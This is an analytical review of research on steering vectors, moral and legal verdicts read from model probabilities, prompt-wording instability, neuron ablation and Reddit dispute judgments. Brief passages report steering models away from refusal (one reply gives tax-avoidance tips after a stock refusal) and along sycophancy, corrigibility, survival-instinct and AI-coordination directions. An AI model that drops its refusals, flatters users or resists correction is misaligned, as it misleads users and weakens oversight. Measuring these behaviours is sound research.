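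Even large shifts on this scale can leave the verdict unchanged. A rise of 2.03 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 7.6. If "acceptable" starts with a 10% share, it ends with 46%, so the verdict is still "unacceptable". This helps explain why steering raised Qwen's overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

It is also unclear which way the direction points. In the paper's layer-by-layer results, steering at the same layer and strength lowers the logit difference on rule-framed acceptable questions by 1.08, but in the main results it raises the difference by 2.03. One passage describes adding the direction as a move toward consequences, while another attributes its effect to a link between rule framing and permissive verdicts. The direction seems to shift verdicts, but the paper doesn't establish whether a more rule-like hidden state makes the model more or less lenient.

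Shi also reworded consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones, without steering the model. This moved the verdicts by an amount similar to steering. Steering may therefore have roughly the same effect as rewording the question, which is a simpler explanation than a change in how the model reasons.

### Does the direction represent a style of reasoning?

On the 32 newly worded examples, the framing probe did worse than a keyword detector (59% against 75%). The probe got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Two classifiers trained on the words and word pairs in the training questions scored 50% and 44%. Shi therefore claims only that the probe picks up something beyond those word statistics, and even that is uncertain with 32 examples.

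Another test left one source of scenarios out of training at a time. The probe was right on 90 to 100% of the examples from three sources but only 52% of those from the fourth, ETHICS Deontology. In that source, both kinds of question begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and only the ending differs. The probe seems to have relied on how a question opens.

Removing the two directions at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the model's verdicts. The model therefore doesn't depend on them at that layer, and Shi doesn't claim that it does. Shi suggests that other parts of the model may carry the same information.

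The most direct test used neutral prompts, which mention neither rules nor consequences. If the direction represented a style of reasoning, prompts whose hidden states lie further toward the rule side should produce reasoning that appeals more to rules. Shi found no such relationship (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). If the p-value comes from the standard test for a correlation, these figures imply only about 25 prompts, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a defender of the "reasoning style" interpretation would need this correlation more than any other result.

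Shi's best evidence for that interpretation comes from ten conflict pairs among the new examples. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug that both a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old need. The older patient was on the waiting list first. The rule-framed version includes the first-come-first-served rule, while the consequence-framed version includes the claim that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. The question in both versions is whether giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable, but the correct labels are opposite.

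Steering raised the number of correct answers to the ten rule-framed questions from four to seven. It changed none of the answers to the ten consequence-framed questions, eight of which were already correct. Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. But Shi also suggests that the consequence-framed answers stayed the same because the model was already confident in them, in which case a general push would not have changed them either. Also, only three answers changed. If steering were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil it, all three changes would go in the same direction one time in four.

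Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the model's own representation of something, either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) compared vectors trained on seven prompt formats for the same behaviors. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Shi treats the conflict pairs as suggestive and describes the finding as sensitivity to reasoning style, not as internalized moral reasoning. Shi writes that a model whose hidden states separate the two conditions has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". The evidence supports that description better than it supports the paper's title, which refers to internal representations of moral reasoning.

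### From option letters to written answers

Researchers often test steering on questions with two lettered options, which are easy to score. A common way to find the direction is contrastive activation addition. The researcher adds the option that shows a behavior to the end of the question and records the hidden state there, then does the same with the opposite option. The steering vector is the average difference over many questions:

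v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this method on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on seven behaviors. Raj chose the layer by measuring how much steering changed the renormalized share of the option that showed the behavior. Raj then chose the most effective strength that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, and kept both settings fixed after that.

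The chosen settings worked just as well on new questions in the same format. The average change in the share was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

Raj then had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior, without being told which replies came from a steered model.

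| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's view) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts or accepting false premises) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

The effect on sycophancy carried over to written answers in both directions. Steering could make the models refuse less but not more. The hallucination score rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, possibly because pushing the hidden state in either direction makes factual errors a little more likely.

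New subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the failure with hallucination, because the vectors worked on unfamiliar questions when the model only had to choose between two options. Raj tested the same vectors on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that wasn't used to choose the vectors. The answers moved in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and steering direction.

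In one of Raj's examples, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes. Llama 3.1, steered away from refusal, still starts with "I can't provide information on that", but then gives several tips for reducing a tax bill. Anyone judging by the first words alone would count this reply as a refusal. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Some steered replies were still going after 4,096 tokens. Raj grouped the replies into 288 sets of three, one for each condition, and left out the 12 sets that contained an unfinished reply. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering away from refusal and five from steering toward hallucination. That is between a fifth and a third of the prompts in those two conditions. A two-option test can't detect this problem because the model doesn't write a reply.

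Steering also lowered the accuracy of written answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 10 percentage points on average, although the settings were chosen to limit losses on the multiple-choice benchmarks to 3 points. Most of the individual drops were too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

The open-text scores should be read cautiously because there were few prompts per behavior and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Raj's limits on capability loss also restricted the steering strength, and stronger steering might have changed the written replies more. But the steering was strong enough to shift the two-option answers reliably, so those answers were a poor guide to what the models would write.

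### Why another study found better transfer

Im and Li (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They compared four ways of computing a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Taking the average difference worked best on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviors. On written replies, it worked best for four behaviors and second best for the other three. Im and Li concluded that their findings generalize to open-ended text.

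Im and Li's result differs from Raj's largely because they learned new vectors for the written replies. They added a full written answer to each question, instead of an option letter, and recorded the hidden state at the end of that answer. Their result shows that the same method can also work when it is trained on written text. Raj tested whether a vector and settings chosen on two-option questions would work on written text without any changes.

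Im and Li also found small effects on written replies for several behaviors. The next table gives the average probability of the option that shows the behavior when they steered toward the behavior and away from it. GPT-4 scored the written replies from 1 to 10, and the last column gives the difference in scores between the two steering directions.

| Behavior | Option, steered toward | Option, steered away | Difference in written score |
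|---|---|---|---|
| One-box tendency | 65% | 32% | 2.66 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 86% | 24% | 2.28 |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 22% | 0.89 |
| Self-awareness | 65% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 28% | 0.44 |
| Refusal | 88% | 23% | 0.40 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 69% | 14% | 0.22 |

Refusal had the largest gap on multiple-choice questions, at 64 percentage points, but a difference of less than half a point in written replies. One-box tendency had the smallest gap on multiple-choice questions and the largest difference in written replies. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Im and Li used the best of several steering strengths for the multiple-choice questions and a single strength for the written replies. Even so, a researcher could not have predicted from the option probabilities which behaviors would change most in written replies.

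These averages also hide effects in the opposite direction. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the option that showed the behavior, adding the vector made that option less likely, by amounts ranging from 7 percentage points for one-box tendency to 53 for survival instinct. The overall average still rose because the vector had a large effect on the other questions. Shi's average shifts in moral verdicts could hide a similar mixture.

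In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) help show which findings carry over from option letters to text. They note that the researchers who introduced contrastive activation addition reported limited transfer from letter-trained vectors to open text. Like Im and Li, Hundia and colleagues trained new vectors on written replies. They had three models write each reply twice, once with an instruction to show a behavior and once with an instruction to show its opposite.

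Their question was whether a researcher can find a good layer for steering without trying them all. They measured how well the positive and negative training examples separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's positions along the direction. Shi chose layer 10 using a measure that equals half the square of d′ when both are computed with the same direction and data.

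Hundia and colleagues typically got 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90 to 100% on written replies, by trying only the three layers with the highest d′. Predicting success on a particular example was harder. For behaviors with a high d′, the position of the steered hidden state along the direction did predict success on multiple-choice questions, but on written replies its predictions were inconsistent across behaviors, models and ways of training the vector. Hundia and colleagues warn that conclusions from single-token tests may not hold for open text.

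Vectors trained on written text can also have weaker effects on other kinds of writing. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) trained vectors for 36 writing-style traits on replies to short general questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, though tweet style became stronger. Formal tone and other traits that affect a whole text were among the easiest to steer. Rhyme and conditional expressions, which appear only in certain places, were among the hardest.

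A steering vector that changes a model's one-word verdict from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" might change only the tone of its written moral advice, or only the recommendation.

### Steering how much context matters

The experiment in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* comes closest to testing this with moral dilemmas. It tries to control how much added context changes the verdict, rather than steering toward a particular verdict.

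The study's dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas adapted from those of Scherrer and colleagues. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist version adds that this could prevent more deaths and crimes. The emotional version describes the hostages' screams, and in the relational version the hostages are "your family". For each version, the researchers measured the change in the probability that a model chooses to break the moral rule, here by killing the leader:

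shift = p(break the rule, with context) − p(break the rule, original)

Most of the average shifts across 22 models were between 0.05 and 0.15. The consequentialist versions usually had the largest effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the relational versions had the largest effect (0.122) and the consequentialist versions the smallest (0.083).

The researchers then steered one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For many dilemmas, they took the difference between its hidden states at the end of the prompt with and without the added context. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely. They calculated the weights from the logits of the option letters A and B. They added the averaged vector at every token, which worked much better than adding it only at the last token of the prompt, as Shi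 did.

The researchers measured forced choices between two actions. Llama answered 32 new dilemmas in the three forms that Scherrer and colleagues used: picking a letter, answering yes or no, or repeating the preferred action. The researchers sampled replies and assigned each one to an action. Only the third form asks for a sentence, and the model just has to copy one of the two actions. The test goes beyond reading the logits of A and B, but it doesn't ask for advice with reasons or conditions.

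Steering changed these choices. At the strongest negative setting, the average shift fell by about 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the kind of context, which took the average below zero for all three kinds. The researchers conclude that steering can increase or decrease the model's sensitivity to context.

However, a simpler explanation also fits the results: the vector may push the model toward or away from breaking rules in general. The vectors had almost the same effect on the original dilemmas, which had no added context. According to the fitted trends, the strongest negative setting lowers the probability of rule-breaking by 0.11 in the consequentialist versions and by 0.125 in the originals. If a developer applied this vector to every prompt, the model would break rules less often, but the gap between dilemmas with and without the added context would stay about the same.

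The researchers didn't steer a model while it reasoned, but they tested two other models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and no steering. The shifts stayed similar, except that Qwen3-8B's consequentialist shift fell from 0.175 to 0.116.

The study also offers some evidence that the answer format affects the vector itself. For the same dilemma and added context, the researchers compared the differences in hidden states across the three question forms using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.44 to 0.50 between the letter form and the repeated-action form, and 0.20 to 0.31 between the yes/no form and the repeated-action form. So even before the model writes anything, much of the change in its hidden state depends on how the researcher asks for the answer, though part of it is common to the formats.

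## Yes-or-no answers to legal questions

Many lawsuits depend on what an ordinary word means, and some judges in the United States have asked language models about this. Researchers have tested the practice with the same yes/no readings used in the moral studies. Law also allows a stricter comparison, because courts normally have to give reasons for their verdicts, and lawyers largely agree on what those reasons must contain.

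### A judge's question about landscaping

When a law or contract doesn't define a word, US courts usually give the word its ordinary meaning, which is what an ordinary English speaker would take it to mean. Judges work this out from their own feel for the language, dictionaries, and occasionally surveys or large collections of text.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an insurer owed anything to James Snell, a contractor, after a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed led to a lawsuit. The policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. Judge Kevin Newsom joined the court's opinion and wrote a separate one, called a concurrence, about how he had tried to work out what the word meant.

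Dictionaries didn't settle the meaning of "landscaping" for the judge. If it has to involve plants, a walkway doesn't count, and if it has to be decorative, neither does regrading a yard to keep the basement dry. His clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word means changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and listed paths, fences and water features along with plants. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT said yes, while Google's Bard said that it depends on whether one defines the word broadly or narrowly, and that there is no right or wrong answer.

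Newsom's main argument for consulting models is that ordinary meaning is about how people talk, and models are trained on a huge range of writing, from novels to comment threads. Their predictions should therefore reflect common usage, including how it changes with context. Models are also cheap and available to both litigants and judges, whereas no court can poll the public about every disputed word. Lawyers might rephrase a question until they like the reply, but they can also choose the dictionary that suits them. A judge who publishes the question and the reply is arguably more open than one who picks a definition without explaining the choice.

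Newsom proposed using models as one aid among several. He recommended trying different prompts and models and reporting the range of results. He came to think that only the first question had been a good one. He thought models were best at showing how people use a word, and less suited to applying it to a particular set of facts.

### One policy in nine wordings

The insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues uses questions of the second kind, so it tests a use that Newsom himself had doubts about. Each of its 138 scenarios includes a policy definition, a loss, and the question of whether the policy covers that loss. The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, none trained to reason before answering.

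The researchers asked about every scenario in nine ways. Two were plain questions, one ending in "yes or no" and the other in "no or yes". One was a negated question, four asked the model whether it agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered lettered options in different orders. The researchers read each verdict from the first-token probabilities. For the negated question, they counted "no" as "covered".

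In one example, modelled on Snell's case, John has insurance that covers claims arising from his landscaping work. He installs an in-ground trampoline, and a customer's daughter is later hurt on it. One wording asks whether the model agrees that "John is covered by the insurance", and another asks whether it agrees that "John is not covered by the insurance". When the researchers switched all the scenarios from the first wording to the second, the share of "covered" verdicts moved by 44 percentage points in the base version of Llama-70B and by 46 in the instruction-tuned version. In each version, at least 60 of the 138 policyholders therefore got a different verdict because of the word "not".

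Other models gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario. On the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it in all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock. Such a model can still look fairly accurate, because most people thought the policy covered the loss in 84 of the scenarios, so always answering "covered" agrees with the majority 61% of the time.

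The nine wordings produced both verdicts in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This figure overstates the models' inconsistency, because some of the questions are hard for people too. One is, in effect, whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. Four of the wordings accounted for two thirds of the minority verdicts, and without them, the remaining five produced the same verdict in about a third of the combinations. The next table shows some of the results.

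| Model | "Covered" on the plain question (of 138) | Unanimous across the other five wordings (of 138) | Best fit with human opinion (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 138 | 109 | 0.01 |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 27 | 0.20 |
| Llama-70B | 28 | 95 | 0.25 |
| Llama-70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 21 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 92 | 0.60 |

Llama-1B was the most consistent model in the table and the least informative, since its answer was "covered" in every case. Consistency across wordings is therefore useful evidence only if the model also gives different verdicts on different cases. The tuned Llama-70B's verdicts often changed with the wording, but on its best wording its probabilities tracked human opinion moderately well. This favors reading probabilities instead of verdicts, because the probabilities contained information that the "yes" or "no" had lost.

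Llama-70B's first-token probabilities also usually matched the answers it went on to write. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 of its replies and found agreement in about 98% of them. That rate is far higher than the older chat models' rate on opinion questions, but the prompts ended with a cue for a final answer, so the replies had little room to begin with anything else.

### Where models and people part ways

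The human judgments came from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each scenario. At that sample size, the share of people answering yes has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, which limits how well any model could fit the human judgments.

GPT-4 had the best fit, and its fitted line shows how its probabilities relate to opinion. Here Δ is the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered", which runs from −1 to 1. The slope and crossing point that the researchers report imply roughly this relationship:

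share of people who say "covered" = 0.565 + 0.26 × Δ

When GPT-4 assigned a probability near 100% that the policy covered the loss, about 83% of people agreed on average. When it assigned a probability near zero, about 31% of people still thought the policy covered the loss. GPT-4's probabilities were much more extreme than the division of opinion they were supposed to represent. With the best cut-off, chosen using the human answers, its scores predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that judges might rely on.

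One of GPT-4's worst misses concerns Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint to dip her work in it. The tub cracks and the paint damages her floor and walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 favored "covered" by 0.85, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

The model may have understood the words correctly, though. The researchers asked it to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house seems to be one. People in the original study were asked whether the policy covered the claim, and many may have said no because paint isn't water. If so, the model and the people answered different questions. A sentence of explanation would probably have settled the matter, but the researchers measured a probability instead.

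Two studies report results more favorable to the practice. Martínez (2025), discussed by Purushothama and colleagues, found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions taken from decided US cases. Martínez concluded that models can track public consensus at least as well as courts do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, found that models reproduce several patterns in lay judgment even where these conflict with legal doctrine. For example, both models and people give more weight to social norms than to economic considerations when judging whether someone was careless. The models got the direction of these effects right but often exaggerated or understated their size.

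*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, and the others gave an ideal one. The models had to give a number without reasoning, so their answers are a numerical version of the bare verdict. These answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favor governments and corporations. The narrow spread is a problem for a judge who wants to know what ordinary people think, even when the average is right, because it hides how much people disagree.

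*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects to some of the evidence on instability. Jonathan Choi had earlier used a model to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that the probabilities varied widely. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that the legally important measure is how often the verdict flips, which Choi didn't report, and that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it. The first point is fair, but flips were common in the insurance experiment, which did report them.

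In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues summarize, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5 with reasoning, was relatively robust to changes of wording, but its answers still didn't match human judgments well. A model can apparently become more consistent without getting closer to how ordinary people understand a policy, which is what ordinary meaning depends on.

### Twenty answers to the same hard case

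A model can contradict itself even when a question is repeated word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 federal appeals cases on which the judges had split. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models, 20 times each per case, which party should win. They set the temperature to 0, which is meant to make a model pick its most probable token every time.

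The models reasoned step by step, often at length, and then named the winner in reply to a follow-up question, so these were not one-token readings. A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers favored the other party.

| Model | Questions with conflicting outcomes | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

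The criterion is strict. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, many of the unstable questions had only one or two dissenting answers. If a model favors the same party in 19 answers out of 20, two lawyers who each ask once will get conflicting answers only about 10% of the time. But 20 tries can also miss instability. If a model favors the other party 2% of the time on a question, all 20 answers will still match about two thirds of the time.

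Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the variation comes from rounding differences, which depend on the order of calculations and on the server that handles a request. These differences are tiny, but they can change the next word when two words are almost equally probable, and this is more likely to happen at some point in a long analysis. The first-token probability avoids most of this variation because it is measured before the model has written anything.

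A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found none of the analyses unsound; the models had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each model sometimes said yes and sometimes no. The original judges had split too, so varying verdicts may reflect a close case rather than poor reasoning. But someone who gets only one of the 20 answers can't tell from a sound, confident analysis that the next attempt might have favored the other side.

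Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the courts barely more often than chance. Low agreement is expected on cases that divided the judges, and o1's summaries may have favored one side. Still, the models agreed with each other on 70 to 79% of answers, much more than with the courts. If a judge follows Newsom's advice to consult several models, the models' agreement may come from similar training.

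The models in that experiment are now old. In a subset of 50 questions, o1 gave unstable answers to 14, probably fewer than GPT-4o would have, although o1's temperature could not be set to 0. But more reasoning doesn't always improve legal verdicts. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether clauses in German employment contracts were legal, and reported declining accuracy in the reasoning models.

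Current models do well on legal tasks with short, agreed answers. Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers a wide range of such tasks, in October with 88.6%. Longer work is harder for them. On micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, which scores realistic legal matters against a list of criteria, the best model in the original evaluation reached 50.8%, and no model met every criterion on any matter. The two tests differ in much more than answer length, but a high score on *LegalBench* does not guarantee a complete legal analysis.

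### Neurons that move a legal answer

If a model can't be relied on to give the same verdict twice, it would help to know what the verdict is based on. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for the neurons that matter for legal questions in seven open-weight models. They scored each neuron on a set of training questions:

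score = activity of the neuron × rate at which the probability of the correct answer rises with that activity

The score estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The researchers averaged the score over the questions for each task, set the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero, and tested the model on new questions. For comparison, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. They did this for three sets of legal questions, from China, the United States and Switzerland, and for tasks in mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation.

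These are the scores of four of the models on the US questions, as percentages:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 0.5% silenced | Random 0.5% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 |

In most models, silencing the selected neurons ruined performance. Some of these neurons mattered for all seven tasks. When the researchers excluded them, silencing the rest mainly hurt the task they had been selected for. In several models, the three legal tasks also shared relatively many important neurons, and silencing those selected for one legal task tended to hurt the others slightly. Onami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have legal components that work across jurisdictions.

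The scores may also partly measure whether a model answered in the required form. All the legal questions were multiple-choice, so a model that had forgotten the law but could still pick an option would sometimes guess correctly. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. In the random control, silencing random neurons more than doubled GPT-OSS-20B's score. This can't have taught the model any law, but perhaps the unchanged model had often failed to answer in the required form.

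The overlap between legal tasks may have a similar cause. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics, whose questions also have short, fixed answers. The shared neurons could therefore help select an answer on any subject. Testing written legal answers would help decide between these explanations, but Onami and colleagues left them out because there is no settled way to grade them. The neurons they found matter for choosing the right option, but a model may use different ones to build a legal argument.

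### Passages that lawyers did not accept as grounds

Another way to explain a verdict is to find the parts of the case that produced it. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tried this with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model that is much smaller than a chatbot and can't write explanations, to classify cases by whether the court had found a violation. They then used two methods to extract the passages the classifier seemed to depend on. MaRC learns which parts of the text it can hide without changing the prediction. ISR scores words in several ways and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

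One legal expert read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. The expert judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. The passages from ISR met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC met neither in seven.

Many of the passages were unreadable, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28", which is the end of a sum of money, a paragraph number and the start of a date. Others stopped just before the important legal fact. A second expert, working by hand, picked whole paragraphs that recounted the events in order. Order matters especially in fair-trial cases, where the violation may lie in the sequence of events. The hand-picked passages were shorter in total than MaRC's and far more adequate.

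Yet MaRC had done well on the usual automatic measures. One measure is how well the classifier's confidence holds up when it is given only the extracted passages, and MaRC scored 0.61, against 0.25 for random passages. Another is how much the confidence falls when the passages are removed, and MaRC scored 0.78, against 0.45 for random passages. Evidently, a passage can influence a classifier without being a reason a lawyer would recognize.

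It is unclear whether the classifier relies on legally meaningless fragments or the methods miss what it relies on. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the classifier was given only MaRC's passages, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 it got from random passages. One expert's verdict on ten cases is also limited evidence, though the fragments are so broken that a second reader would probably not have found them convincing.

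### What a court must supply besides the outcome

Lawyers commonly divide a legal judgment into the issue, the rule that governs it, the application of the rule to the facts, and the conclusion. A yes/no reading covers only the conclusion. In Snell's case, two courts reached the same conclusion on different grounds.

| | District court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Was the work "landscaping"? | Had Snell ruled out such work in his insurance application? |
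| Rule | Undefined words have their ordinary meaning | Under Alabama law, the application is part of the policy |
| Application | By the dictionary definitions, it was not | He had stated that he did not build recreational or playground equipment |
| Outcome | Not covered | Not covered |

The first ground affects any contractor whose policy covers landscaping, while the second affects only those who made a similar statement when they applied. The choice of ground also determines what the losing side can argue on appeal. Snell could challenge the district court's reading of the dictionaries. Newsom thought Alabama's supreme court had misread the statute about applications. A federal court has to follow a state's highest court on that state's law, but he could still point out the problem, only because the reasoning was written down.

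ChatGPT's "yes" to the trampoline question is also consistent with the outcome. The work may well have been landscaping, but Snell would still have lost. Someone who took that "yes" to mean that his claim should succeed would have got the case wrong, because the question left out an issue that affected the result.

Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Snell's policy covers him. This agrees with both courts, but the probability could be the same whether the model relied on the dictionaries, the application or a general tendency to say "no". Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each step would show the model's answer on that step, but not whether its final answer depended on it. It would also give the model the list of issues, and finding the decisive issue was a large part of the work in this case.

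Reducing judgments to two labels can introduce errors into research data. Namazov and colleagues found that an earlier collection of human rights cases labelled 3,549 training examples as showing no violation, but only 652 of those labels were correct. Most of the other cases were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

Written reasons can mislead as well. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models cite legal authorities more readily than they depend on them in their reasoning. A model trained specifically for legal reasoning did no better overall than general-purpose ones. But a lawyer who doubts a written argument can look up the cited case and show that it doesn't apply, which isn't possible when the model gives only a probability, such as 0.9.

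## Everyday disputes judged with and without a required verdict

A court has to decide a dispute, but a language model can give advice about one without saying who was at fault, unless the prompt requires a verdict. A 2026 study measured the effect of requiring one, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. The researchers gave the posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt required a verdict, compared with 9.2% when it contained only the story.

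The models wrote out their verdicts, so the results are not probabilities. But the standard prompt asked for the verdict label first, which makes its results close to a one-token reading.

### One dispute in four formats

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend often has caffeine and then gets severe anxiety. She asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. The narrator ends the post by asking whether they are the asshole for questioning her decision.

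Under the standard prompt, a model picks one of five labels and then explains its choice in a paragraph. The labels mean that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault in the tea dispute, and one blamed the girlfriend.

In the second format, the model gives its explanation before the label. The third moves the instructions into the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. In the fourth, the model receives only the post, and a second model later sorts its reply into one of the categories.

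The researchers also edited the posts. In the tea dispute, they replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator, and Claude called the behavior "paternalistic". The events were the same in both versions, but a reader might reasonably think worse of a narrator who shows no doubt, so the switch isn't clearly a mistake.

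The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from those given with the standard prompt and the original post. The last three rows are based on 100 unedited posts.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Small edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive remarks by the narrator | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
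| Narrative viewpoint | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Bare story | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed no more verdicts on average than asking the same question twice. GPT-4.1 was the one exception. It rarely changed its verdict when asked the same question again, but did so nearly twice as often after small edits.

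The 24.3% figure for viewpoint is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of three changes. The researchers retold each post in the third person or as a neutral first-person account, removed every reference to Reddit, and changed the labels in the prompts, for example from "You're the Asshole" to "At_Fault". Oh and Demberg had already found that new labels alone can alter moral answers.

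Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed 8.3%. A researcher who reads the first token after a verdict-first prompt would therefore get a different result in a fair number of cases if the model explained itself first. The effect varied a lot between models, with verdicts changing about twice as often as under repetition for Claude and more than five times as often for GPT-4.1.

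These rates probably overstate the effect on a typical forum post, because verdicts that blamed the other party were the most stable and made up only about a third of the sample of 1,200 original and edited posts that the researchers used to compare formats. In the whole collection, they made up 55.6% of verdicts.

### How much of the gap is sorting error?

The model outputs its own label in the first three formats, but the classifier assigns the label in the bare-story format, so some of the 55% may reflect the classifier's mistakes.

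Suppose a model replies to the tea dispute with this advice: "It's hard to watch someone you love feel anxious. Next time, make the tea and ask her later whether she wants help cutting down." One reader might find no verdict in the reply. Another might read its kindness to the narrator as a verdict that no one was at fault. A third might notice that "next time, make the tea" implies that the narrator should have made it this time.

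The same difficulty arises in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which used a model to judge whether advice affirms what a user did. The model's instructions list the most common mistakes, chiefly treating sympathy for the user's feelings or praise for the user's character as approval of the action. In the Reddit study, the classifier's instructions for the rewritten posts include a similar warning, but those for posts in the original forum style don't.

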